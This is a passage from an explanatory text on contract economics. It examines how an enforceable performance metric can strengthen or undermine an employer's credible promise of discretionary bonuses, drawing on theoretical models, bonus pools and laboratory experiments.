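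This works for v up to about 10.3. At that point the firm can still promise about 0.41, but with any more distortion the metric adds too little profit to support a promise of any size. (Strictly, if γ = 3 and v is above 5, μa has to be more than 1 in some years, which is impossible for a probability. Making the metric half as responsive to effort and doubling the bonus on it solves the problem and leaves the other figures unchanged.)

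Baker and colleagues use this case to explain why Lincoln Electric can promise such large bonuses alongside its piece rates. In their account, the piece rates make the workers productive, so the firm has a lot to lose by cheating them.

### What happens after a broken promise

The metric can help or harm the promise, depending heavily on whether we assume the machinist will still work for pay based on the count after the firm has cheated her of a bonus.

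Baker and colleagues think it natural to assume that she would, but they give a reason she might not. An enforceable contract that runs for years usually also depends on some trust. A worker on piece rates may hold back because she fears that the firm will cut the rate if she produces too much. If the machinist earns 50 cents a valve and has a very good year, a court will make the firm pay for the valves she has made, but it won't stop the firm from offering 40 cents next year. If the firm has just cheated her of a bonus, it may not be able to convince her that it won't cut the rate. She might then refuse to work for it on any terms, or work slowly.

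If breaking a promise also makes pay based on the metric unworkable, the firm's fallback is zero however good the metric is. The formula for a firm that would have to close then applies at every v. With v = 1 and a discount rate of 8%, it gives a credible bonus of 0.76 instead of 0.08. So an employer judging whether a metric will undermine its bonuses needs to know both how accurate the metric is and whether workers would trust the employer to run it fairly after a broken promise.

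The size of the punishment is also open to question, because the model assumes that the machinist never believes another promise after the firm breaks one. But the firm and the machinist would both gain by making up and starting again, and if the firm expects this, it has no reason to keep its promise in the first place. Baker and colleagues leave this problem aside. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, describe a solution that Eric van Damme published in 1989 and Jonathan Levin later applied to contracts of this kind. The two sides go on cooperating after a broken promise, but on terms that give all the future gains to the side that kept its word. No new arrangement would then suit both sides better, and the firm that cheated still loses its share of the gains.

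In most of these examples, the firm has to set a negative salary to leave the machinist with exactly 0.02, which is rare in practice. For example, with a promised bonus of 0.69 and no metric, she would pay about 0.02 a year for the job and earn it back in bonuses. If the firm couldn't charge her, it would have to use a lower rate on the metric and would earn less from its fallback. But by the same arithmetic, the fallback would still be profitable for exactly the same values of v (those below 19/6). So a good metric can still weaken the promise, although the numbers in the table would change.

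The separate bonus for each measure is another restriction. Budde later reworked the model to let the firm choose how to combine its measures.

### The same effect when effort is visible

Baker and colleagues assume that the firm can't see effort. Schmidt and Schnitzer, in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Contracts*, find the same two effects when the firm sees everything the worker does but can prove only some of it in court.

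The argument starts from a condition that MacLeod and Malcomson proved in 1989. An agreement that no court will enforce can last only if the two sides' combined future gains from continuing it are at least as large as the effort the worker could save by shirking. How they divide the gains doesn't matter, because a worker with a lot to lose has a reason to work to avoid being fired, and a firm with a lot to lose can credibly promise her a bonus for working.

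Suppose that speed costs the machinist $40 of effort a month and care costs her $60. Together, she and the firm gain $12 a month more from the agreement than they could get elsewhere, and they value the future gains at ten times that, or $120. If no court can check either speed or care, she could save $100 by shirking on both, but the agreement holds because the two of them would lose the $120.

Now suppose a counter makes speed enforceable. She can no longer shirk on speed, so the temptation falls to $60. But if the agreement breaks down, the firm can still hire her to work fast and carelessly. If this produces a joint gain of $7 a month, the breakdown costs them only $5 a month, or $50 in all. That is less than $60, so the agreement about care collapses.

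The counter would help if hiring her for speed alone were unprofitable. Suppose the full agreement gains them only $8 a month. Without the counter, she could save $100 by breaking the agreement and they would lose only $80, so it fails. With the counter, she could save only $60 and they would still lose $80, so the agreement holds.

These two examples illustrate Schmidt and Schnitzer's main result. An enforceable contract on part of the job reduces the temptation to cheat but can also reduce the punishment for cheating, and either effect can be larger. In the model of Baker and colleagues, the temptation is the bonus itself. The metric doesn't reduce the bonus directly, so it can help only by making the relationship more profitable.

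Schmidt and Schnitzer also show that a firm may have to pay for an enforceable contract it would rather do without. Suppose a lawyer could write a contract covering the whole job, for a fee. The firm and the worker would rather rely on trust and save the fee. But if either cheats, they can go to the lawyer the next day and carry on much as before. Unless the fee is high enough, the prospect of having to pay it won't deter cheating, so they have to hire the lawyer from the start.

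### When the judgement is distorted too

The supervisor in the main model is never wrong about the value of the work, but Baker and colleagues also consider one who sometimes is. His judgement is favourable with probability εa, where ε has a mean of 1 and a variance of u, and the machinist knows ε when she chooses her effort. He may be swayed by how shiny a valve is, or he may know what happens in his workshop but not in the rest of the firm. Either way, she can work harder when effort impresses him most, even if it creates no more value than usual.

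The main results still hold. In particular, a metric can make a larger promised bonus credible by making the relationship more valuable. As the judgement gets more distorted, the firm promises a smaller bonus based on it and pays more based on the metric.

Baker and colleagues leave out the derivation, but the algebra is short if ε and μ are independent. When the firm could fall back on a profitable metric-only contract, the largest credible bonus becomes

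(2k − 4γr) / (k + u),

where k is again v/(1 + v). (If the judgement is very distorted, the firm may prefer to promise even less than this.) With v = 3 and a discount rate of 8%, a perfect judgement supports a bonus of 0.72. If u is 0.5, the bonus falls to 0.43, and the rate on the metric doubles from 0.07 to 0.14.

The formula also shows that the credible bonus reaches zero at v = 12/13 whatever the value of u, that is, whether the supervisor is excellent or mediocre. The harm from a distorted judgement grows with the square of the bonus, so it is negligible when the bonus is very small. A better supervisor therefore can't help if the firm would break even a promise of a tiny bonus based on a perfect judgement.

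Above that point, better judgement helps. Baker and colleagues suggest using several supervisors with independent biases, since work that appeals to one may not impress the others. They give the example of university tenure committees, where some members may favour teaching and others research or collegiality. If the machinist had two such supervisors, each with a bias variance of 0.5 and control of half the bonus, the variance of their average bias would be 0.25 and the credible bonus would rise from 0.43 to 0.54. Keeping the evaluators' names secret can also make it harder to tailor work to their preferences.

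### Discretion over what the metric pays

A supervisor can also judge the metric instead of the work. Suppose he can tell at the end of the year whether the count was easy or hard to raise. Baker and colleagues show that the firm could, in principle, remove the distortion by paying 1/μ for success on the metric. In a year when the count responded half as much as usual to effort, the firm would pay twice as much. The machinist would then make the best possible effort every year.

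But no court can check μ, so the firm would be tempted to claim that every year had been easy. It would be most tempted after a hard year, when it owes the most. The firm can partly solve this by guaranteeing a basic rate on the metric and leaving only the rest to discretion, because it can't avoid paying the guaranteed part by lying.

For example, suppose μ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so v = 0.25, and keep γ = 3. The ideal payment for success on the metric is 2 in a hard year and 0.67 in an easy one. If the firm leaves the whole payment to discretion, it will keep its word only if its discount rate is at most 0.83%. If it guarantees 0.67 and promises another 1.33 in hard years, it will keep its word at rates up to 1.25%.

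If the discount rate is a little higher than that, the best contract guarantees more than 0.67. In easy years effort is already at its best level, so the first small increase in the guarantee pushes it only slightly too high and does hardly any harm. In hard years effort is too low, so the same increase does much more good. At a discount rate of 2%, the firm should guarantee about 0.75 and promise another 0.53 in hard years. The machinist then works 12% harder than is ideal in easy years and makes 64% of the ideal effort in hard ones. With the best fixed rate of 0.8, the machinist would work 20% too hard in easy years and make only 40% of the ideal effort in hard ones.

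At 2.5% or above, no discretionary payment is credible in this example, so the firm has to use the fixed rate. That limit is far below the 8% in the earlier examples, partly because a firm using a metric with v = 0.25 already captures 80% of the possible gain before deducting the outside wage, so it has little to lose by breaking its promise. Baker and colleagues also assume that the supervisor identifies μ perfectly after the event, though they concede that such judgements are likely to be incomplete or imprecise in practice.

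## Contracts that keep the promised bonus credible

Baker and colleagues found that a good metric can make a promised bonus worthless. Their result assumes that the firm pays the bonus on top of metric pay, that it saves money by calling good work poor, that the machinist can tell when the firm is lying, and that she will still work for metric pay afterwards. A firm can write contracts that avoid some of these conditions, and the others don't always hold.

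### Paying the bonus in place of metric pay

Suppose the firm expects to owe the machinist $800 this month for her count and has promised her $1,000 for good work. If the bonus comes on top of the metric pay, the firm saves $1,000 by withholding it. In the 2008 version of his paper on distorted measures, Budde suggests adding an opting-out clause to the enforceable contract, which lets the firm pay a fixed $1,000 instead of whatever it owes for the count. The firm then informally promises to use the clause whenever her work is good. If it breaks that promise, a court will still make it pay for the count, so it expects to save only $200.

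These numbers fit Budde's model if ideal work is worth $1,200 a month to the firm and costs the machinist $600 in effort. On metric pay alone, she would do work worth $800 at a cost of $400. She ends up $400 ahead either way, so a bonus slightly above $1,000 persuades her to do the ideal work. The joint gain is $600 with the bonus and $400 without it, and the firm sets the salary so that it keeps any increase. Cheating would save the firm $200 once but lose it $200 in every later month, so it keeps its word at any discount rate up to 100% a month.

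Without the clause, Budde's firm promises her a share of the value she creates. To get ideal work, it would have to promise her all $1,200, and it would keep that promise only at discount rates up to about 17%. A lump sum for reaching a target would reduce the promise to $600 and raise the limit to 33%. The clause accounts for the rest of the improvement.

Budde gives a formula for a metric's congruity. With f₁ and f₂ again for what the tasks add to true value, and g₁ and g₂ for what they add to the metric, it is

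congruity = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)² / ((f₁² + f₂²)(g₁² + g₂²)).

If we draw the f's as one arrow and the g's as another, this is the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is also the share of the ideal gain that the firm gets from metric pay alone, here $400 out of $600, or two thirds. (In the model of Baker and colleagues, the same share is 1/(1 + v).)

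Suppose a better counter raises congruity to 0.8. The firm would owe $960 for the count and promise $1,080. It would save $120 by cheating but lose only $120 a month afterwards. A better metric reduces the temptation and the punishment by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect whether the firm pays the promised bonus. Budde concludes that the two kinds of pay always complement each other under the clause, and that a better metric never makes the firm worse off.

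With a separate bonus and a discount rate of 50%, raising congruity from one third to two thirds cuts the credible bonus rate from 0.75 to zero, and the firm's share of the ideal gain falls from 96% to 67%. With the clause, the firm gets the whole ideal gain at both levels of congruity. Even at a discount rate of 300%, the clause lets the firm replace half of the metric pay with a bonus and capture three quarters of the gain that the metric misses. If metric pay alone would lose money, a better metric lets the firm replace a larger share of the metric pay.

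(Separate bonuses also survive better metrics in Budde's model than in that of Baker and colleagues. At 8%, they become worthless at a congruity of 0.93 instead of 0.52. This is because Budde's firm pays a moderate bonus every period, while the firm in the other model pays a large one after an occasional success.)

The clause has to set a fixed sum, because no court can check the quality of the work. If the firm could pay less for worse work, it would call the work bad and pay the smaller sum to avoid the metric pay.

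The firm must also decide on the bonus before it knows the metric. If the counter already showed that a breakdown had cut the month's metric pay to $300, the firm would save $700 by withholding the bonus. If it showed $1,100, the firm would rather pay the $1,000 bonus, even for bad work. Budde notes that annual accounts suit the clause because they come out after a manager's superiors have had time to judge the year's work. The clause would not work with a score that updates every minute, unless the firm could hide the score from whoever decides on the bonus.

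In a 1998 model by Pearce and Stacchetti, which Budde describes, the firm learns about the agent's work only after the metric is known. The agent dislikes risk, so the bonus both motivates her and evens out her income.

If the metric had no noise, the timing wouldn't matter. Budde's paper on balanced scorecards gets a similar result by basing the bonus on true value minus metric pay, so that the firm promises only what the metric leaves out. With a noisy metric, this formula would make the bonus very large whenever the count was very low by chance, and the firm would refuse to pay it.

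Budde assumes the firm's judgement is exact. If the supervisor sometimes misjudged good work, the machinist would want a larger bonus to make up for the risk of missing it, and the promise of a larger bonus is harder to believe. If the supervisor's errors were related to the counter's, he could also use her work to guess the count, and refuse the bonus when he expected the count to be low. Budde compares the arrangement to a firm that gives a manager profit-sharing certificates and buys them back before announcing its earnings, but he gives no example of a firm that does this.

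### Fixing the total in advance

A firm gains from giving a poor rating only if it keeps the unpaid bonus. If it has committed to paying two machinists $800 between them and the supervisor decides only how to divide it, the firm saves nothing by underrating either of them. A court can enforce the total without knowing whose valves were better. The promise is credible even if the firm doesn't expect to employ the machinists again.

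Such a total is called a bonus pool. Ederhof, Rajan and Reichelstein (2010), in *Discretion in Managerial Bonus Pools*, credit Baiman and Rajan with showing, in a 1995 model, that a firm can create better incentives by using unverifiable judgements in this way. They also describe how a metric can set the total. At Aetna, an American health insurer, the size of the 2007 pool depended on financial performance (55%), managing health costs (16%), profitable growth (16%) and "constituent focus" (13%). A committee of the board then set each executive's bonus after a subjective review.

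In this design, the metric sets the size of the bonus pool, and human judgement determines who gets it. Judgement therefore has more force in years when the metric is high, and a good rating earns nothing if the metric is low enough to empty the pool.

A bonus pool protects workers only if the firm can't change its total. Ederhof and colleagues cite a survey by Murphy and Oyer in which 42% of the firms gave their boards discretion over the total as well. Those boards could still save money by rating everybody poorly.

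*Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (2023) models a firm that has to motivate a worker to make an effort and a manager to report on it truthfully. A manager who doesn't pay the bonuses himself saves nothing by underrating workers, but he may have other reasons to misreport, and the firm might overrule him.

One drawback of pools is that a machinist's pay depends on the errors in her colleague's rating as well as her own. She gets less when her colleague has a good month, even if her own work hasn't changed. *Subjective Performance Indicators and Discretionary Bonus Pools* (Rajan and Reichelstein, 2006) shows that pools are the best way to motivate a group through judgements alone, but cost more than contracts based on verifiable measures. The extra cost is small if the judgements are precise or the group is large. The paper also finds that when the firm has a metric as well, the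 best relative weights differ from those in models with only verifiable measures, so the rule that weights should follow precision doesn't carry over to pools.

The workers can also cheat the firm together. *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents* (Baldenius and Glover, 2010) models two workers who work together repeatedly and see each other's effort. The supervisor also sees their effort perfectly. If only one of them works, that worker gets the whole bonus pool. Otherwise they split it.

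Suppose working costs each machinist $100 a month. If they work together for only one month, a fixed pool of $200 is enough to get both to work. Each gets $100 if both work, and anyone who shirks while the other works gets nothing. But they also get $100 each if both shirk. Two machinists who expect to work together for years can agree to keep shirking, because whoever breaks the agreement wins the whole pool once but then has to work for a share of it every month. At a discount rate of 10% a month, the firm would need a pool of $2,200 to tempt one of them to break the agreement.

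The firm can reduce this cost by paying out the pool only if the team succeeds on a verifiable measure, since a team that shirks will usually fail. Suppose the chance of success is 80% if both work, 50% if one does and 20% if neither does. The table uses Baldenius and Glover's formulas to compare bonus pools with separate promised bonuses, which the firm keeps paying to protect its reputation. The amounts are what the firm expects to pay the two machinists each month. If it could contract on effort directly, it would pay $200.

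| Arrangement | Discount rate 10% | Discount rate 40% | Discount rate 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate promised bonuses | $200 | $200 | $533 |
| Pool paid only if the team succeeds | $259 | $243 | $218 |
| Fixed pool | $2,200 | $700 | $300 |

A discount rate of 200% is like having a one-in-three chance of still working together next month. At that rate the firm wouldn't keep its promises to the machinists, so without a pool it would have to base all their pay on the team's result. Longer relationships make the firm's promises more credible, but they also make it easier for workers to collude against a pool. Baldenius and Glover suggest job rotation as a partial remedy, because it shortens workers' time with each other without shortening their time with the firm.

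Bonus pools do worst when each worker's effort strongly affects the value of the other's. The firm has to stop the workers from both shirking if one person's effort achieves little alone, or from taking turns shirking if one person's effort is nearly enough. In either case, the firm can reduce the cost somewhat by enlarging the pool only when the team's result is informative, but a fixed pool may cost less if the workers are very impatient and their efforts depend on each other.

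Finally, a supervisor might not use his discretion. Ederhof and colleagues report an experiment by Fisher and others in which bonus pools improved efficiency when the employer could choose how to divide the pool but not its total. They also cite an experiment by Bailey and others in which managers tended to divide the pool evenly and to rely too much on verifiable measures. An even split costs the firm the same as any other, but it gives nobody a reason to do better work.

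### When the worker can't check the judgement

So far, the machinist has known whether her work was good, which let her tell when the firm was cheating. If only the supervisor knows, the machinist can't distinguish an honest poor rating from a dishonest one.

A firm with only one worker can still avoid the temptation to underrate her by committing to pay out a fixed total, but any money she doesn't get has to go to someone else. For example, the firm might give it to charity. MacLeod (2003) analyses contracts of this kind in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*. Lang (2023) summarises earlier work as showing that these contracts can't motivate workers without payments to a third party. The firm and the worker both lose that money, so they want a contract that gives away as little as possible.

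MacLeod finds that the best contract compresses pay. According to Ederhof and colleagues' account of his result, the worker gets the full sum unless her rating is the lowest possible one. An example shows why. Suppose the supervisor gives three ratings, with these probabilities:

| Rating | If she takes care | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5% | 30% |
| Fair | 25% | 35% |
| Good | 70% | 35% |

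The firm wants to make care worth $100 a month to the machinist. Care reduces her chance of a poor rating by 25 percentage points, so if the firm withholds money only for that rating, it has to withhold $400. A careful machinist still gets a poor rating 5% of the time, so the firm gives away $20 a month on average. If it withheld money only for a fair rating, it would have to withhold $1,000 and would give away an average of $250 a month. A poor rating is the strongest evidence of carelessness, so the firm should attach the whole penalty to it and pay the same for fair and good work.

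The judgement keeps its full incentive force of $100, although nearly every careful worker gets the same pay. Bunched ratings alone, like those of the teachers described earlier, therefore do not show that a judgement has no force. But a machinist who is already sure of avoiding a poor rating has no reason to improve from fair to good.

In a long relationship, the firm can give up future cooperation instead of money. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin 2000, published as an article in 2003) compares performance that both sides see with performance that only one side sees. The firm can use the same pay scheme in every period if both sides see performance, but if only one does, the best agreement includes some chance that the two will part even though neither has cheated.

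Suppose the promised bonus is $400 and the firm's future gains from the relationship are worth $2,000. If a poor rating leads to a 20% chance of separation, giving one saves the firm the $400 bonus but loses it an expected $400 in future gains, so it gains nothing by lying. However, the firm will sometimes lose a careful machinist because she had bad luck.

A good metric makes this worse if the firm can go back to metric pay after the separation. If the metric would preserve all but $800 of the $2,000, the chance of separation would have to rise to 50% to keep the ratings honest. If it would preserve all but $300, even certain separation wouldn't be enough. The fallback problem is more severe when workers can't check their ratings, because the firm has to give up cooperation regularly rather than just threaten to.

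Workers usually know something about the quality of their own work, and a contract can use that knowledge. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, study what they call an authority contract, in which the evaluator reports first and the worker responds. Her pay depends only on his report, and she uses her own information to punish him if he lies. For example, she might file a complaint that costs the firm money but earns her nothing. Similarly, Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, find that pay should depend only on the evaluator's information if the worker dislikes risk and the evaluator's information is more precise than hers.

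Evaluators can learn less from finished work when workers use AI. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models academics who hire research assistants at low wages and promise strong recommendation letters to those who work hard. An assistant can use generative AI to produce polished routine work with little effort, which Wang calls "effort laundering". The academic could keep every promise and still give assistants little reason to work hard, because a lazy assistant's work looks much like a diligent one's. Wang expects credible letters to rely more on creative work that the academic can watch in progress, and recommends disclosing AI use and running limited oral or replication checks. The paper is about AI that workers use, not AI that monitors them.

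### When a court can sometimes check the judgement

A firm can help a court check a judgement by writing down what counts as good work. In *Incentive provision when contracting is costly*, Kvaløy and Olsen (2012) assume that the probability that a court can verify the quality of work depends on how much the firm spends on the contract.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a court could verify good work and enforce a $400 bonus. A firm that refuses to pay can expect to settle for $120, so it saves $280 instead of $400. If cooperation is worth $30 a month more than the best arrangement without trust, and the discount rate is 10% a month, breaking the promise costs $300 in future gains. The promise therefore holds, as long as the contract that makes enforcement possible costs no more than $2 a month. It would fail if the work were completely unverifiable, because the firm would save the full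 $400.

Cheaper verification could also make the promise fail. In Kvaløy and Olsen's model, the firm and worker go back to one-off contracts that rely on the court after a breach. If cheaper verification made those contracts worth another $3 a month, breaking the promise would cost only $270, less than the $280 the firm would save. Schmidt and Schnitzer found the same two opposing effects. Kvaløy and Olsen show that higher contracting costs can therefore lead to stronger incentives.

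Monitoring software that recorded how the machinist made each valve would help if it made the firm's promise easier to enforce while metric pay remained a poor substitute, but it would do harm if it mainly helped the firm do without her trust.

Kvaløy and Olsen's model also shows that the bonus stated in a contract can overstate the incentive it provides. Their one-off contracts state the largest bonus allowed, but the two sides settle for less. With a 30% chance of verification, a stated bonus of $1,000 provides an incentive of only $300. A firm with a good reputation could get more effort by stating a bonus of $400 and paying it in full.

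### Making up after a breach

A good metric can still undermine the promise even if the two sides reconcile after a breach on terms that favour whoever kept their word, as described earlier. If the machinist demanded too much in return for reconciling, the firm could hire someone else and pay them by the metric. The firm's profit after cheating can't fall below what it would earn that way, unless new workers refuse to join a firm that has cheated.

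With the opting-out clause, a much shorter punishment is enough to deter the firm from cheating. In the example above, the firm saves $200 by cheating and loses $200 for each month that it has to rely on metric pay. Two months of metric pay would deter it at any discount rate up to about 62% a month. Without the clause, the firm would save $1,200 by cheating on a bonus based on value, and deterring it would take seven months even at a discount rate of 1%. The machinist doesn't have to punish the firm forever, so her threat is easier to believe.

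Workers in a team may be able to make a stronger threat. Suppose that in Baldenius and Glover's model the chance of success is only 30% when one machinist works, but still 80% when both do and 20% when neither does. If the firm cheats, they can both threaten to stop working. Since neither wants to work alone, the firm would need a very large bonus on the team's result to be sure of getting both back to work. By the model's formulas, this threat would make the ideal promised bonuses credible at discount rates up to 700%. It can make a promise credible even when everyone knows the relationship will end after two periods, because the machinists can threaten to shirk in the second.

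But the machinists would also hurt themselves by carrying out the threat. Baldenius and Glover note that Bernheim and Whinston, in a 1998 paper, rule out punishments that leave everyone worse off than another available outcome. Under that stricter rule, the limit in this example falls from 700% to 60%.

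## Laboratory tests of promised bonuses beside enforceable pay

Baker and colleagues argue that a good metric weakens a promised bonus because the employer has less to lose by breaking its word, which we can call strategic crowding out. But a machinist might expect a smaller bonus from a firm with a counter for other reasons. If stingy firms are the ones that install counters, the machinist could take the counter as a sign of stinginess. Or there could be motivational crowding out, where the counter makes people less willing to return a favour, so that the same care earns a smaller bonus or the same wage buys less care.

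Experimenters have looked for these effects by paying people, usually students, according to how they do in simple games. Whether the same two people will meet again matters a great deal, because a fallback affects behaviour only if cheating now hurts the cheater later. So if enforceable pay weakens a voluntary bonus between strangers who will never meet again, the fallback can't be the reason.

### Choosing the worse contract

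Sloof and Sonnemans (2011), in *The interaction between explicit and relational incentives*, come closest to varying the fallback directly. Their subjects played a repeated trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then repay or exploit that trust. The game had two versions, and the one that paid worse represented a bad enforceable contract. After playing both, subjects chose which one to play.

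It can make sense to choose a game that pays less when players don't trust each other. Suppose two players get $20 each in a round without trust and $40 each if the first trusts the second and the second repays that trust. If the second player cheats instead, he gets $60. He gains $20 in that round but loses $20 in every later round, because nobody trusts him again. This deters him only if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. If a round without trust pays only $10, cheating costs him $30 in every later round, so a 40% chance is enough. At 45%, two selfish players could therefore earn $40 each per round in the game that pays $10 without trust, but only $20 each in the game that pays $20 without trust.

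Sloof and Sonnemans's subjects behaved broadly as this reasoning predicts, cooperating more in the worse game. When the game had no fixed last round, they cooperated even more and were more likely to choose the worse game.

This supports the fallback explanation, but Sloof and Sonnemans point out that reciprocity predicts the same choice. Someone who gives up a safe payoff shows trust, and the partner may want to repay it. The effect of repetition is better evidence for the fallback, since reciprocity doesn't depend on future rounds. In the experiment, the agent chose between the games, whereas in most firms the employer decides whether to install a counter.

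### When a court can check only part of the quality

In *Strategic Incomplete Contracts*, Erkal, Wu and Roe (2014) let the buyer, who is in the employer's position, design the contract. The buyer offered a seller a price for one item, stated the quality she wanted and could promise a bonus. A computer acted as the court. In one treatment it could enforce any quality. In the others it could enforce only a coarse standard, which separated poor quality from adequate but not adequate from excellent. Buyers could always leave quality out of the enforceable contract and rely on trust.

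With perfect enforcement, 81% of trades used complete contracts, and nearly half of all trades reached the ideal quality. With coarse enforcement and an 80% chance of another round, about 65% of trades used incomplete contracts, which left out even terms the computer would have enforced for free. When the chance of another round was only 50%, most trades used complete contracts.

The effect of the 50% treatment fits the strategic explanation. With an 80% chance of continuing, a buyer can expect four more rounds, and with a 50% chance only one. If trust is worth $10 a round to her, she can credibly promise a bonus of up to $40 in the first case and $10 in the second. Students are presumably just as fair in short relationships as in long ones, so fairness alone wouldn't predict the switch. (A longer relationship does give people more time to find out whether their partner is fair.)

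The results for bonuses were also much as Baker and colleagues would expect. Buyers tended not to pay bonuses that were too large to be worth paying. Sellers tended to reject offers that looked too good to be true, and on average they were right. When the promised bonus was too small to justify the effort, sellers delivered poor quality. Buyers were not especially good at choosing what bonus to promise. In one tally in the published version, *Putting relational contract theory to the test* (Erkal, Wu and Roe, 2022), only 29% of offers promised a bonus that the buyer would have had a selfish reason to pay.

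This experiment doesn't show that a better metric can do harm. The buyers with perfect enforcement stopped relying on trust because they no longer needed it, whereas in the theory the harm comes from a middling metric. Erkal and colleagues compared a perfect court with a coarse one and didn't test a series of metrics in between. They also used only one performance measure, because they thought two might be too complicated for many subjects.

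### How people punish a broken promise

*Naughty or nice?*, a paper on buyers and sellers in long-term relationships, tests the interaction more directly by combining a binding bonus for meeting a measurable criterion with promises that nobody enforces. In theory, the binding bonus could either strengthen or undermine the promises. In the laboratory, it sometimes strengthened them but did not undermine them as predicted. The paper suggests that people may not punish cheating in the way assumed in the model.

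The fallback argument assumes that a cheated machinist stops believing promises but keeps working for metric pay. If people instead quit or quickly forgive, a better metric doesn't undermine the promise in this way.

Erkal and colleagues also found that subjects often punished inefficiently, rather than continuing to trade on terms that favoured whoever had been cheated. They suggest that concern for fairness may limit how lopsided people let those terms become, and how willing they are to keep trading at all. If many real workers would rather quit than accept metric pay from an employer who cheated them, the main model of Baker and colleagues overstates how easily a good metric destroys the credibility of a promised bonus.

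### Adding a fine to a bonus between strangers

In *Contracts, Fairness, and Incentives* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2004), students in Munich played ten rounds, each with a new, anonymous partner whose past behaviour they couldn't see, so neither player could gain from building a reputation. The agent chose an effort from 1 to 10. Each unit was worth 10 tokens to the principal, and the agent's cost rose from nothing at an effort of 1 to 20 tokens at 10. Both players observed the exact effort.

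The principal could promise the agent a bonus that nobody would enforce, or she could pay 10 tokens for a monitoring system. The system had a one-in-three chance of catching an agent who did less than she demanded, and an agent who was caught paid a fine of up to 13 tokens. The expected fine was therefore at most 4.3 tokens, which was enough to make a selfish agent choose an effort of 4 but no higher.

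If everyone were selfish, a promised bonus would be worthless as an incentive, and principals would do much better with the fine. In two sessions with 20 to 24 students each, principals could use either one but not both. From the sixth round on, about 90% of the contracts used a bonus. Principals earned an average of 27 tokens with the bonus and lost an average of 9 with the fine. Part of the loss came from demanding more effort than the fine could enforce. But in other sessions, where no bonus was available, even principals who demanded no more than the fine could enforce earned only 8.6 tokens on average.

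Many principals paid for effort without having to. On average, the bonus rose by 2.9 tokens for each extra unit of effort, although agents who did more than the minimum got no bonus in 21% of cases. A principal who announced 10 more tokens paid only about one more. The bonuses were closer to a reward for effort than to a promise kept, so the agents' incentive came mainly from the principals' sense of fairness.

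Principals who relied on the agents' fairness instead did badly. They offered a generous wage in advance and asked for high effort in return, but an extra 10 tokens of wages raised effort by only about 0.4 units, worth 4 tokens. Fehr and colleagues conclude that the person who loses less from misplaced trust should trust first. An agent who chooses an effort of 7 risks 10 tokens, while a principal who pays a generous wage in advance may risk far more.

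In three more sessions, principals could also combine the bonus with the fine. About two thirds of their 339 offers used the bonus alone, and the rest used both. The table gives averages, all in tokens except effort.

| | Bonus alone | Bonus and fine |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's effort | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Bonus paid | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Extra bonus per unit of effort | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Principal's profit | 24.7 | 24.0 |
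| Agent's income | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Total earnings | 43.9 | 36.5 |

The third row shows the incentive force of the principal's judgement, which was almost halved when there was a fine. The difference is statistically strong, even after allowing for each principal making several decisions. Effort held up because the fine made up for the lost incentive. With only the bonus of 1.6 tokens per unit of effort, a selfish agent would stop at an effort of 3. Raising effort to 7, roughly what principals demanded, would cost him another 8 tokens and earn him 6.4 more in bonus, but it would also save him an expected fine of up to 4.3.

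Total earnings were 7.4 tokens lower under the combination, but this was because the fine cost 10 tokens to set up. If the fine had been free and everyone had behaved the same way, the combination would have produced slightly higher total earnings, and principals would have made about 34 tokens instead of 24. A firm that already owns a counter has no such setup cost. So the experiment is good evidence that a metric can go together with a weaker bonus, but much weaker evidence that a firm should leave the metric unused.

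The fallback can't explain the smaller bonuses, since the principals had no future with the same agent to protect. That leaves motivational crowding out and character. Perhaps a principal who has set a fine feels that she has already dealt with the agent's effort and owes him less for it. Or perhaps the less fair principals chose the fine, and would have paid small bonuses anyway. The experimenters matched agents to principals at random, but the principals picked their own contracts, so we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing the two kinds of contract. An experimenter could find out by requiring randomly chosen principals to use the fine. If they paid bonuses as large as everyone else's, the fine would only be a sign of the principal's character.

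Whether counters only reveal stingy employers or make employers stingy hardly matters to the agent in the short run, but it matters to the firm. An agent who sees a fine in the contract should expect a smaller bonus either way. If counters only reveal stinginess, a generous firm can install one and win back its workers' confidence by paying its bonuses, but if they cause it, the firm should worry that its own supervisors will become stingy.

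The popularity of the bare bonus also depended on the alternatives. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) let principals choose between a bonus, a trust-based wage and a share of the revenue. A large majority chose to share the revenue, which was also the most efficient contract and split the earnings fairly evenly. So people don't seem to avoid enforceable pay as such. The enforceable option that Fehr's principals turned down was an expensive and rather weak fine.

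### Lower wages after enforceable pay

Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2024), in *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation*, ran eight experiments on a related question. They use "crowding out" to mean a fall in voluntary effort, not a fall in the incentive force of a judgement. In their basic game, the principal offers a wage and the agent then chooses an effort from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort is worth 35 to the principal. The first unit is free to the agent, and each further unit costs the agent 7. Nothing forces the agent to work for the wage, so a selfish agent would choose the minimum effort.

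In other versions, the principal could add a fine for missing a target or a bonus for reaching it. This bonus was enforceable, unlike the one in Fehr's experiment. Each was capped at 80, enough to make a selfish agent choose an effort of 12. Two selfish players could therefore share 343 a round. At full effort they would have 567 to share, so the other 224 depended on goodwill.

The experiments varied whether people played the basic game before facing fines and bonuses, and whether they changed partners every round or kept the same one. Agents gave no more effort than well-designed fines and bonuses enforced, although they were willing to give extra effort when the contract left it to them. The fines and bonuses also reduced cooperation in the basic game after they were removed. This effect was largest between partners who stayed together, even though staying together otherwise raised effort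 a lot.

Effort can fall after such an experience because the principal pays less or because the agent does less for the same wage. Suppose an agent gives one unit of effort for every 20 in wages. If the principal cuts the wage from 300 to 200, effort drops from 15 to 10, even though the agent responds to wages as before. Effort also drops to 10 if the wage stays at 300 but the agent now wants 30 for each unit. Gächter and colleagues estimated the contribution of each and found that most of the crowding out came from lower wages. The relationship between wages and effort changed little.

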